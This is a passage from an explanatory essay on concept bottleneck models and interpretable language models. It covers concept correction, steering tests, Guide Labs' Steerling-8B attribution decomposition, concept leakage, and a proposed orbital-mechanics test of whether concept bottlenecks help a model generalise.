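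The classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary model on Yelp reviews (98.1% against 97.8%), but only with a step called concept correction. Without it, accuracy was 93.1%. The step sets a concept's training score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text, so a negative review that praises the food would get a zero for "amazing flavours". The class therefore partly determines the concept labels, as the species does in the bird data, and the gain may come from concept scores that match the class more closely but describe the text less accurately.

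The text generator has a concept layer and, beside it, a set of unnamed values. Both contribute to the score for each possible next word. To stop the unnamed values from duplicating the concepts, the researchers train a small classifier to detect the concepts in those values, while training the values to make the classifier fail.

Sun and colleagues measured detection by checking whether the right concept had the highest score. They measured steering by setting one concept to a high value, generating text, and checking the text's topic with a separate classifier. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the model detected the category 99% of the time with or without the extra training. Steering worked 76% of the time with the training but only 21% without it, so nearly perfect detection did not show that the concepts controlled the text.

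Successful steering is limited evidence that a model reasons like an expert. When someone turns up the concept "sport", the model can write about sport simply because the concept makes words like "match" and "team" more likely, even if it doesn't understand the rules of any game.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger concept layer. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces a language model with eight billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts, and a further 100,000 or so "discovered" concepts that it learned without labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how these concepts affect the model's output.

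Just before the model chooses a word, it has a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. The concept layer splits this into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of the discovered concepts, and e is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score for any word is the sum of the scores from these three parts. For example, the word "goal" might get 3 points from "football", 1 from the discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing "football" from that sum lowers the score by exactly 3.

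The sum is exact by definition, because e is whatever remains after subtracting k and u, yet the company presents this exactness as a guarantee of faithful attribution. If someone swapped the numbers for "football" and "baking", e would make up the difference and the total would still be right. The less the model relies on e, the more the concepts matter. Guide Labs discourages that reliance by randomly dropping parts of e in training, and reports that removing e entirely has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

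The company tested the model on held-out text and reports that it detects named concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, and that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to its word scores. The 84% includes both named and discovered concepts, so concepts with human labels may account for much less. The company also says that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

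A concept's label may not describe everything that drives the output. Guide Labs acknowledges this and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The calculation would correctly measure how much that concept contributed, but a reader would wrongly attribute all of it to sport. This is the same leakage problem as before, and the model has far too many concepts for anyone to check by hand.

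The layer's position also limits what its attributions can show. If someone asks what happens to gravity when the distance doubles, the layer might attribute the word "quarter" to a concept such as "classical mechanics", but earlier layers have already done whatever calculation led to that word. The attribution could be the same whether the model had memorised the sentence or applied the law. Detection, steering and benchmark scores do not distinguish these two cases, so they are not evidence of reasoning from principles.

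### The force test for a concept bottleneck

Researchers do not seem to have run the force test on a CBM, but they could do so with simulated orbits. They would train three networks of the same size to predict the next position of a planet:

1. A CBM whose concepts are the planet's position relative to the star, its velocity and the star's mass.
2. A network that learns to predict the same concepts as an extra output, with no bottleneck.
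3. A network with no concept labels.

Force must not be one of the concepts, or the researchers would be supplying the answer. They would then fine-tune each network on a few forces, measured per kilogram of planet because the orbit does not reveal the planet's mass. The CBM should use only its concept scores for this new task.

The scale of the concepts matters. If M is the star's mass, the pull per kilogram is G·M / r², and taking logarithms gives

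log(pull) = log G + log M − 2 · log r

A linear label predictor could represent the law exactly, with weights of 1 and −2, if it received the logarithms of mass and distance, but not if it received the raw values. Choosing logarithms gives the model part of the law, so the other two networks should get the same help.

The stars used in fine-tuning need to vary in mass. If they all had the same mass, a weight of 0 on mass would fit perfectly, and the model would predict half the true pull for a star twice as heavy. The test should include heavier stars and wider orbits than any in training. It should also include pairs of planets on identical ellipses around stars of different masses, because a model that relies only on an orbit's shape would predict the same pull for both planets. Chi and colleagues similarly gave their physicists problems with the same objects but different laws.

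If the CBM did better than both other networks on the heavier stars, the bottleneck would probably have helped it learn something general. If the second network did as well as the CBM, the improvement would be due to the concept labels. The researchers should also run a simple formula search on the true masses and distances. If the search recovered the law from the same few examples, whoever chose the concepts would already have solved most of the problem.
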